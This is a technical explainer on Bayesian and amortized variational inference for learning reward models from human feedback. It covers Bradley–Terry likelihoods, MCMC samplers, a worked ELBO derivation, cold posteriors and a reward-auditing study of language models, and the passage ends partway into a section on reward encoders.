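# Amortized variational inference for reward models

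## Inferring a reward from human feedback as a Bayesian problem

A reward model is a learned function that scores a state, an action or a written answer by how much people would want it. Engineers train reward models on human feedback and use the scores to train robots, game-playing agents and language models. Most reward models output a single number for each input. Some output a probability distribution over possible rewards, which also indicates how strongly the feedback supports the score. Amortized variational inference is a way to build the second kind. It trains one neural network to produce the distribution for any input, instead of running a separate inference for each one. The network approximates the posterior distribution over rewards given the feedback, as defined by Bayes' rule.

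### Why a single learned reward hides something

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to supply the reward. Writing one by hand is hard, and *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in a hand-written reward can lead to unsafe behaviour even in a well-specified environment. Feedback is easier to give, because someone who could not write a formula for good driving can still drive, or say which of two drives was better.

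Language models are now the most familiar case. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards answers that score highly. Engineers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a linear layer that has one output, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes.

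Training selects the one reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable, but many quite different functions fit about equally well. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tests this with ten reward models trained on the same preference data. Their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4 on each of four test sets. Some of that variance could be a harmless constant offset between models, but the differences between answers' rewards also varied substantially. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a similar result for 25 models. They were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. On data unlike it they diverged, most of all when their pretraining had started from different random seeds, and the score from any one model would not have shown this disagreement.

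### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Bayesian approach keeps all the reward functions that the feedback leaves plausible and gives each a weight. Write $R$ for a reward function and $D$ for the feedback. The prior $p(R)$ is the distribution over reward functions before any feedback arrives. The likelihood $p(D \mid R)$ is the probability of the observed feedback if $R$ were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the feedback:

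$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\,p(R)}{\int p(D \mid R')\,p(R')\,dR'}.$$

The prior is a modelling choice. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) suggests a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero for problems where most states hardly matter, and a distribution with peaks at both ends for planning problems, where a few goal states have high reward and the rest have little.

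The likelihood needs a theory of how people produce feedback. For comparisons the usual theory is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of their reward difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modeling a judge who perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the formula follows exactly (with $\beta = 1$).

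The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliable the judge is. If A is better than B by one unit of reward, the judge picks A only about 52% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, 73% with $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% with $\beta = 5$. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the formula, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careful judge with mild preferences from a careless judge with strong ones. Modellers generally fix $\beta$ in advance, which amounts to choosing the unit of reward.

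Demonstrations need a different likelihood, because an expert who acts well is often giving something up now for the sake of later. A driver who brakes before a bend loses speed. What makes braking a good choice is the optimal action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$: the total reward to expect, with later rewards discounted, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally under $R$ from then on. The Boltzmann-rational model says that the expert chooses actions with probability

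$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all actions available in $s$. It is the Bradley–Terry idea with more than two options and with long-run value in place of immediate reward. Again $\beta$ sets the reliability: at zero the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert almost never makes a mistake. The likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded choices. Other kinds of feedback, such as ratings and emergency stops, have likelihoods of their own.

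### A worked example with three options

Suppose that three answers A, B and C have unknown rewards $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ with independent standard normal priors, and that $\beta = 1$. A judge compares A with B four times and prefers A three times. Nobody compares C with either answer.

The likelihood is $\sigma(d)^3\,\sigma(-d)$, where $d = r_A - r_B$. It is highest when $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, or $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Rewards of 1.10 for A and 0 for B reach that maximum, as do 101.10 and 100, with any reward for C. Zeng and colleagues note that no unique reward function maximizes this kind of likelihood unless the modeller fixes the reward of one reference option. Even that would not determine C's reward relative to the others here, because no comparison links C to them.

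The posterior does better because the prior rules out absurd values, and it is no narrower than it should be. The posterior mean of the difference $d$ is 0.75 rather than 1.10 because the prior pulls it towards zero. The table gives standard deviations before the feedback, after the four comparisons, and as the number of comparisons between A and B goes to infinity.

| Quantity | Prior | After 4 comparisons | After endless comparisons |
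| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $r_A - r_B$ | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0 |
| $(r_A + r_B)/2$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $r_C$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $r_A - r_C$ | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.22 |

The comparisons reduce the uncertainty about the difference between A and B, but not about their average level or about C. The last row matters most in practice, because a system that has to choose between A and C is still nearly as unsure as when it started, even after a million comparisons of A with B. A model trained for the single best fit would also output a number for C, but that number would come from its starting weights and architecture.

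### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

Comparing C with A would resolve the ambiguity about C, but other ambiguities remain after any amount of feedback of the same type. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to state $s_1$, from which it moves at random to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain this behaviour.

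*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward with infinite data. Even perfect knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping, which replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reward added on entering a state cancels, after discounting, with the reward subtracted on leaving it, so the relative values of actions and the expert's behaviour stay the same. The second redistributes reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

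Comparisons can in principle reveal more. If people compare fragments of behaviour of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, and their errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, then infinite data determine the reward of every possible transition. This result depends on people making errors, because the frequency of errors shows how large a reward gap is. Comparisons by a judge who never erred would reveal only an ordering. The result also requires the error model to be correct, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say that real people are rarely perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

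The remaining ambiguity often doesn't matter, because all the shaped rewards above share the same optimal behaviour. An agent that trains in the environment where the feedback came from can use any of them. But if the agent moves to a new environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward which fits the old one perfectly can assign arbitrary expected rewards to any action whose consequences have changed. Ambiguity can also matter when episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't affect a comparison of two equally long segments, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can change which behaviour is optimal when an episode can end early. For example, a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason never to finish.

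### Sampling from a posterior that nobody can compute

The posterior is hard to compute when there are many rewards to infer, because the denominator of Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible reward function. For three options, a computer can find the posterior by brute force, trying 100 values for each reward, or a million combinations. For a grid world with 144 squares, the same method needs $100^{144}$ combinations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there is also no formula for the posterior outside a few special cases.

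Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets round the integral by drawing samples from the posterior without ever computing its density. In its simplest form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, it works like this:

1. Start from some reward function $R$.
2. Propose a small random change to it, giving $\tilde R$.
3. Compute the ratio $\dfrac{p(D \mid \tilde R)\,p(\tilde R)}{p(D \mid R)\,p(R)}$. The integral is the same above and below the line, so it cancels.
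4. Move to $\tilde R$ if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at $R$ if the move fails.
5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. The method assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, which may be lopsided or have several peaks. It needs many steps, however, because the chain rejects most large jumps, and small jumps produce samples that closely resemble one another.

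Ramachandran and Amir applied MCMC to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations, where even a single step takes a lot of computation. Step 3 requires the likelihood of the demonstrations under $\tilde R$. That likelihood depends on $Q^*_{\tilde R}$, and computing $Q^*_{\tilde R}$ requires finding the optimal behavior under $\tilde R$. The sampler must therefore solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem for every reward it proposes, including those it rejects. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this computation by storing the best policy for the current reward. If that policy is still optimal after the small change in reward, the new action values can be computed with linear algebra; if not, a few steps of policy improvement are usually enough to make it optimal again.

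That helps only in very small environments. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured how long PolicyWalk takes per effective sample, a count that gives less weight to samples that resemble each other. It took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144. At the last rate, a thousand effective samples for a 12-by-12 grid take almost three days. When the inner problem requires a deep network, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) estimate in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each solve takes hours of training and that thousands of solves are needed.

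One remedy is to propose action values first and compute the reward from them. Computing action values from a reward requires solving the whole problem, but computing a reward from action values only requires subtracting the discounted value of the best action in the next state from $Q^*(s,a)$. ValueWalk, a sampler by Bajgar and colleagues that works this way, needed only 0.77 seconds per effective sample with 144 states, but it still took between 2 and 19 hours on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Researchers continue to use both samplers on small problems. In the experiments of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the sampling restarted from scratch at every round of new demonstrations.

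### How comparisons avoid the inner loop

The demonstration likelihood requires the inner loop, but the Bradley–Terry likelihood does not, because it doesn't contain $Q^*$. To score a proposed reward against a comparison of two recorded trajectories, one sums the reward along each and takes the difference, without needing to know what optimal behaviour would look like. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used this property to build Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) and applied it to Atari games with raw pixel input.

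Brown and colleagues first train a network to turn each game frame into 64 features, $\phi(s)$, and then freeze it. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, and MCMC samples only the weights $w$. Since the features never change, the program can add them up along each trajectory once and store the total $\Phi_\tau$. The reward of a whole trajectory is then $w^\top \Phi_\tau$, which takes 64 multiplications to compute. With 66 preference labels, one for every pair among 12 demonstrations, they drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw a single sample for the same games.

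Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games, though the preference labels came from the true game scores, not from human judges. The spread of the samples was also useful. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that does nothing, which survives until the emulator times out and scores zero points. Its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game, which is another case of the bonus-for-every-step problem. But the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, against 31.5 for the policy that played, so its predicted return varied far more across the sampled rewards.

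A low 5th percentile indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may still be good. In Breakout, a policy with a true score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, probably because no demonstration had scored above 32 and the data could not show whether the upper rows of bricks were worth hitting. After two more ranked trajectories and a new sampling run, its 5th percentile rose to 289, while the do-nothing policy's fell from 1 to −13.5.

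Demonstrations can be better data than comparisons. In small grid worlds, with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning clearly beat Bayesian REX, whose comparisons had to be made by ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour. Bayesian REX also depends on frozen features for its speed. If the sampler changed every weight in the network, each proposal would require running the full network over every frame of every demonstration. With the features fixed, the posterior covers 64 weights and does not account for uncertainty about whether the features are the right ones.

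## The evidence lower bound, derived and computed for one comparison

Even fast Monte Carlo sampling draws a long chain of rewards for every new set of feedback. Variational inference instead uses optimization to find the member of a family of simple distributions that is closest to the posterior. A single comparison is enough to show every step, and small enough that the right answer is known.

Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the reward difference between two answers, with a standard normal prior. (In the three-option example the prior was on the separate rewards, which made the prior on $d$ somewhat wider.) A judge chooses A once. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$ the likelihood is $\sigma(d)$, and the denominator of Bayes' rule, called the evidence, is

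$$p(D) = \int \sigma(d)\,\mathcal N(d; 0, 1)\,dd = \tfrac12 .$$

The prior favours neither answer, so by symmetry the evidence is $\frac12$ and the log evidence is $\log\frac12 \approx -0.693$. The exact posterior density is $2\,\sigma(d)\,\mathcal N(d;0,1)$, with mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. There is no finite maximum likelihood estimate of $d$, because $\sigma(d)$ keeps rising as $d$ goes to infinity.

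### From the evidence to the bound

A variational family is the set of distributions that the optimizer can choose from. Here it contains every Gaussian $q(d) = \mathcal N(m, s^2)$, so the optimizer searches over two numbers, $m$ and $s$. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, say the family should be flexible enough to come close to the posterior but simple enough to optimize. Unlike a Monte Carlo chain, variational inference does not become exact with more computation, because the posterior may lie outside the family.

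The obvious objective is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, but computing it requires the evidence, the very integral to be avoided. The way round starts from the definition of conditional probability. For every value of $d$,

$$p(D) = \frac{p(D, d)}{p(d \mid D)}, \qquad p(D,d) = p(D \mid d)\,p(d).$$

Take logarithms, then add and subtract $\log q(d)$:

$$\log p(D) = \big[\log p(D,d) - \log q(d)\big] + \big[\log q(d) - \log p(d \mid D)\big].$$

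The left side doesn't contain $d$, so it stays the same when both sides are averaged over draws of $d$ from $q$:

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D,d) - \log q(d)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}(q)} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_q\big[\log q(d) - \log p(d \mid D)\big]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(d \mid D))}.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The first term is therefore a lower bound on the log evidence, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and the gap between them is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. Since the log evidence does not depend on $q$, any change of $m$ and $s$ that raises the ELBO reduces that divergence by the same amount. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs).

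Writing $p(D,d)$ as likelihood times prior gives the form that programs use:

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D \mid d)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(d)\,\|\,p(d)\big).$$

Two KL divergences are now involved, and they are easy to confuse. The one in this formula is from $q$ to the prior, and it is easy to compute. The other, from $q$ to the posterior, is the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence, and it is unknown in any realistic problem.

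### What each term rewards

The expected log-likelihood is high when $q$ puts its probability on rewards that make the observed feedback likely. On its own it would push $m$ towards infinity in this example. The KL term charges $q$ for departing from the prior. For a Gaussian and a standard normal prior it has a closed form. The two averages it needs are

$$\mathbb E_q[\log q] = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi s^2) - \tfrac12, \qquad \mathbb E_q[\log p] = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac12(m^2 + s^2),$$

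and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m,s^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big) = \tfrac12\big(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big).$$

The $m^2$ term penalizes moving the mean. The other terms sum to zero at $s = 1$, and their sum grows as $s$ moves away from 1 in either direction, without limit as $s$ goes to zero. A distribution concentrated on a single reward would therefore have an ELBO of minus infinity, however well that reward explained the feedback. With several independent Gaussian rewards, the total penalty is the sum of the individual penalties.

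The expected log-likelihood has no closed form, but we can integrate it numerically in one dimension. The table gives the result for three candidates, and the last column shows the distance to $\log\frac12$.

| Candidate $q$ | Expected log-likelihood | KL to prior | ELBO | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathcal N(0, 1)$, the prior | −0.806 | 0 | −0.806 | 0.113 |
| $\mathcal N(0.41, 0.83)$ | −0.601 | 0.092 | −0.693 | 0.0001 |
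| $\mathcal N(1, 0.25)$ | −0.338 | 0.818 | −1.156 | 0.463 |

The third candidate fits the choice best but has by far the worst ELBO, because a single choice is too little evidence for such a large and confident difference. The second has the mean and variance of the exact posterior, and the tiny gap between its ELBO and the log evidence is almost entirely due to the posterior not being exactly Gaussian.

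In larger problems the last column is unavailable, so an ELBO of −0.806 could come from a good approximation in a model that explains the feedback poorly, or from a poor approximation in a better model. Researchers still use the ELBO to choose between models. Blei and colleagues note that this sometimes works in practice but is not justified in theory.

### Gradients through random draws

With thousands of rewards, numerical integration is impossible, so the optimizer has to estimate the expected log-likelihood from random draws. Suppose the program draws $d = 0.5$ from $q$ and evaluates $\log\sigma(0.5)$. The result no longer contains $m$ or $s$, so gradient ascent has nothing to differentiate, even though a different $m$ would have led to different draws.

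The reparameterization trick moves the randomness out of the way. Instead of drawing $d$ directly, the program draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and sets

$$d = m + s\,\varepsilon .$$

The distribution of $d$ is unchanged, but $d$ is now a differentiable function of $m$ and $s$. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(d)$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{ELBO}}{\partial m} = \mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[1 - \sigma(d)\big] - m, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{ELBO}}{\partial s} = \mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\,(1 - \sigma(d))\big] - s + \frac1s .$$

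One draw of $\varepsilon$ gives an unbiased estimate of both slopes. At the prior, a draw of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives $1 - \sigma(0.5) = 0.378$, so the estimated slope is 0.378 for $m$ and 0.189 for $s$. A draw of $-1$ gives slopes of 0.731 and −0.731. Averaged over all draws, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.21, so the Gaussian moves to the right and narrows. $m$ stops changing when it equals the average probability of the choice the judge did not make, at about 0.41.

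The score-function estimator avoids differentiating the likelihood. It multiplies $\log\sigma(d)$ by the slope of $\log q(d)$ with respect to $m$. It is also unbiased, but noisier. At the starting point of this example, its variance for the slope in $m$ is about 1.58, against 0.043 for the reparameterized estimate, so in its plain form it needs about 36 times as many draws for the same precision. *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick* (2018) studies this difference. The reparameterization trick requires a likelihood that is differentiable in the reward, as the Bradley–Terry likelihood is.

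### Ten choices that agree

Suppose the judge compares A with B ten times and picks A every time. The likelihood becomes $\sigma(d)^{10}$. Each candidate's expected log-likelihood is ten times what it was, while its KL penalty stays the same, so the feedback counts for much more relative to the prior.

The exact posterior moves to a mean of 1.71 with variance 0.44. The evidence is 0.029 (log evidence −3.54), about thirty times the $(1/2)^{10}$ for a judge who chooses by coin toss, because under the model a judge who has picked A before is likely to pick it again. After one choice, the posterior gives a 59% probability that the next will also be A. After ten, it gives 83%, well short of the certainty that maximum likelihood would give. The candidates now rank very differently.

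| Candidate $q$ | ELBO, one choice | ELBO, ten choices | Gap, ten choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathcal N(0, 1)$ | −0.81 | −8.06 | 4.52 |
| $\mathcal N(0.41, 0.83)$ | −0.69 | −6.10 | 2.56 |
| $\mathcal N(1, 0.25)$ | −1.16 | −4.19 | 0.65 |
| $\mathcal N(1.71, 0.44)$ | −1.79 | −3.55 | 0.004 |

The Gaussian that fit the posterior nearly perfectly after one choice fits poorly after ten. The one that now fits well would have been the worst of the four after a single choice. Even the best Gaussian fits slightly less well than before because the posterior now has a longer right tail, since ten wins out of ten are stronger evidence against small differences than against large ones.

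This is per-example inference. The numbers $m$ and $s$ are fitted to one dataset and don't determine the values for another, so the optimizer has to run again when the feedback changes.

### A weight on the KL term

Many programs multiply the KL term by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D \mid d)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \lambda\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D \mid d)^{1/\lambda}\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big).$$

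The expression in large brackets on the right is an ordinary ELBO in which the likelihood has the exponent $1/\lambda$. As Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, show by the same rearrangement, its optimum over all distributions is a tempered posterior, proportional to $p(D \mid d)^{1/\lambda}\,p(d)$. The prior is unchanged, but each piece of feedback counts $1/\lambda$ times. For a judge who chose A once, this gives:

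| Weight $\lambda$ | Choices effectively counted | Mean of $d$ | Variance of $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | ½ | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.71 | 0.44 |

With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, one choice produces exactly the same posterior as ten. The objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence when $\lambda$ is below 1, as *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) points out. For $\mathcal N(1.71, 0.44)$ and one choice, it equals $-0.195 - 0.159 = -0.355$, which is above the log evidence of −0.693.

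Treating $\sigma(d)^{10}$ as the likelihood of a single choice does not, in general, save the Bayesian reading. Wenzel and colleagues explain that the probabilities of the possible observations have to sum to one, and $\sigma(d)^{10} + \sigma(-d)^{10}$ does not. At $d = 0$ the sum is 0.002. Dividing by the sum gives a proper likelihood, which here simplifies to $\sigma(10d)$ and describes one choice by a judge ten times as reliable. The posterior then has mean 0.79 and variance 0.38, quite different from the posterior after ten choices. The missing probability could instead go to a third outcome that never occurs, but Wenzel and colleagues reject this as "entirely non-Bayesian".

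In some datasets, however, the third outcome is real. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, considers image collections that keep a label only if $S$ people independently agree on it. A surviving label then has the likelihood of one person's label raised to the power $S$, as if $\lambda = 1/S$, and the third outcome is disagreement. The same argument would apply to comparisons kept only when ten judges all chose A. The match is inexact because fitting only the kept cases leaves out the information in the discarded ones. Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy images, each labelled by about 50 people. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement, and by about 20% on a random selection. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a tempered posterior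 is always a proper posterior, though under a different combination of likelihood and prior from the one the modeller wrote down.

People usually choose a small weight on the KL term because it improves predictions. Wenzel and colleagues list published image classifiers and similar networks with weights from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tests several approximate methods on three image datasets and still finds the effect. Variational inference with independent Gaussians did markedly better with an artificially narrowed posterior, and replacing the Gaussian prior with three other types made little difference. Cheng and colleagues raise the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power. Aitchison shows that with a Gaussian prior, this is equivalent to weighting the KL term and changing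 the prior's variance. All these experiments concern distributions over classifier parameters, so they are indirect evidence about rewards.

Reward models use such weights too. MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, searches for a weight between 0.001 and 2 that does well on a validation measure, and reports stable performance over a broad range. The effect of a given weight depends on whether the log-likelihood is summed or averaged. The objective as written in the paper averages it over the items of each feedback type, and for one type with $N$ items, an average with a weight of $1/N$ is the ordinary ELBO divided by $N$. Still, a weight chosen for performance also sets the width of the resulting distribution. In the table above, the variance of $d$ falls by almost half between the last two rows without any new feedback.

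### The same fit for a language model's objective

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to infer what training has taught a language model to pursue. The experiment uses a base model and a copy trained by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Both models continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens. Each pair of continuations counts as one comparison, with the trained model's text as the winner.

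The reward $w^\top\phi(o)$ has the same form as in Bayesian REX, but the frozen features of the text $o$ are the language model's own internal states, averaged over the text. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero and the likelihood is Bradley–Terry. Where Bayesian REX samples the weights, Bou and colleagues fit a mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight has its own mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ and no correlation with the others. The fit repeats four steps 3,000 times:

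1. Draw a standard normal $\varepsilon_j$ for every weight and set $w_j = m_j + s_j\varepsilon_j$.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of a random batch of 256 pairs, and scale it up to the size of the full dataset.
3. Subtract the KL divergence from the prior.
4. Move every $m_j$ and $\log s_j$ a small step up the gradient.

The scaling in step 2 keeps the weight on the KL term at 1. Without it, the program would compute the bound as if the 256 pairs were the whole dataset.

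The inferred reward ranked the trained model's text above the base model's in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On a second task, with a helpfulness model as the hidden reward, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both. Bou and colleagues then split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. When they trained the base model on the mean reward from round 1, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on the mean rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original classifier did. Since this training used only the means, the gain came from a better estimate of the reward, not from using its uncertainty.

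Bou and colleagues take the posterior's narrowing over successive rounds as evidence that ambiguity about the reward is falling. Some of the narrowing should reflect this, since each round adds new pairs. But when they compare five rounds with one, the posterior is far narrower after five (the log-determinant of its covariance is −897, against −196 after one), and pairwise accuracy is slightly lower. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same pairs arrive in one batch or five. If both fits used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation, perhaps because five rounds also allow five times as many optimization steps.

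When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the posterior variance of the reward separated the affected continuations from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean reward (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The variance also correlated with a text's distance from the training data at 0.989, but some correlation is likely with a linear reward because its variance, $\sum_j s_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2$, grows as the features move away from their training average of zero, whether or not the inferred reward is wrong there.

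Scoring a new text with this posterior takes two weighted sums. Updating it with new comparisons takes another 3,000 steps, and auditing a different language model, which has different features, requires fitting a new posterior from scratch.

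## What the network takes in and what its posterior describes

Each fit in the last section started from scratch and applied to one set of feedback. Amortized inference replaces many such fits with one longer optimization, which trains a network to output the result of a fit. After training, each new set of feedback requires one pass through the network.

Suppose there are $N$ cases, such as $N$ judges, and $x_i$ is the feedback in case $i$. Per-example inference treats every mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ as free parameters and optimizes them separately. Amortized inference, as *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) defines it, computes them with one function that all cases share:

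$$(m_i, s_i) = f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ELBO}(m_i, s_i;\, x_i).$$

The optimizer now adjusts only $\theta$, the network's weights. Training still computes the gradient of the ELBO with respect to $m_i$ and $s_i$, then uses the chain rule to get the gradient with respect to $\theta$.

If judges compare A with B, the network's input can be the number of times a judge chose each. For a judge who chose A in a single comparison, the network should output a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, and for one who chose A ten times out of ten, a mean of 1.71 and a variance of 0.44, as in the tables above. After training on enough judges, it should also come close for a judge who chose A seven times and B three times (mean 0.61, variance 0.32), even if the training data contained no such judge. The network cannot do better than a separate fit for each judge, because the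 separate fits could always use the same means and variances. The amount by which it does worse is called the amortization gap.

### Where the idea comes from

Amortizing inference means spreading out the computation it takes, as Marino (2020) explains in *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections*. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the term for algorithms that do much of their computation in advance so that later queries are fast. The usual citation, *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014), is about people. In the study, 146 people guessed which officers in a small army had taken bribes. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, answers to the harder question correlated with what each person's earlier answer implied ($r = 0.28$). When the simple question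 came later, they did not ($r = -0.11$). Gershman and Goodman concluded that people store and reuse inferences, whereas most algorithms start afresh for each query.

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the neural-network version in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* and called the shared function a recognition model. Their variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder maps a datapoint, such as an image, to a Gaussian over a latent variable $z$, and the decoder maps a draw of $z$ back to a distribution over images. Both train together on the ELBO, using the reparameterization trick and, in their experiments, a single draw per image. Kingma and Welling compared this with a method that ran a Monte Carlo sampler for each image, but they could not apply the sampler efficiently to the full set of handwritten digits. In a reward model, the decoder predicts feedback instead of reconstructing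 the input.

### The output head

The last layer of a Gaussian encoder is simple. Kingma and Welling compute a hidden vector $h$ from the input, and then

$$m = W_1 h + b_1, \qquad \log s^2 = W_2 h + b_2.$$

The network outputs the logarithm of the variance because a linear layer can produce any real number, while a variance has to be positive. An output of −0.19, for example, means a variance of 0.83.

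If the latent variable has several components, the head outputs a mean and variance for each and no correlations between them. Kingma and Welling call this a simplifying choice. It matters for rewards because comparisons make them correlated. In the three-option example, the exact posterior after four comparisons has a standard deviation of 0.84 for $r_A$ and 0.89 for the difference $r_A - r_B$. The best pair of independent Gaussians gives 0.76 and 1.07, so it understates the uncertainty in A's reward and overstates the uncertainty in the difference. Even with endless comparisons, the exact standard deviation of $r_A$ is still 0.71, because the comparisons don't reveal the common level of A and B. The independent Gaussians can reduce the uncertainty in the difference only by reducing it in both rewards, so their standard deviations go to zero.

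### Encoders for sets of feedback

When the input is a collection of comparisons, the order shouldn't matter. The likelihood is a product over comparisons, so shuffling them leaves the exact posterior unchanged. An encoder can guarantee the same property by applying one function $g$ to each comparison, adding up the results, and applying a second function $\rho$ to the sum:

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} g(x)\Big).$$

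*Deep Sets* (2017) proves that every order-independent function of a set can be written in this form when the possible elements are countable. In the proof, the elements are numbered and $g$ maps element $k$ to $4^{-k}$, so each set has a different sum, which $\rho$ can map to the required output. In practice $g$ and $\rho$ are neural networks, as *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) describes.

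An average, like a sum, ignores order, but it also discards the number of choices. Ten identical choices of A have the same average as one, so the encoder must output the same Gaussian for both. If the two cases are equally common in training, the average of their ELBOs is the ELBO for a judge who chose A five and a half times, and the encoder learns a mean near 1.3 and a variance near 0.5. This Gaussian is far too confident after one choice and not confident enough after ten. Self-attention, in which each element's output is a weighted average over all elements, also loses the count if its outputs are then averaged and the network has no other access to the count.

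### Reward encoders

Researchers use "amortized" for two kinds of reward model. Their encoders take different inputs, so the models behave quite differently after training.

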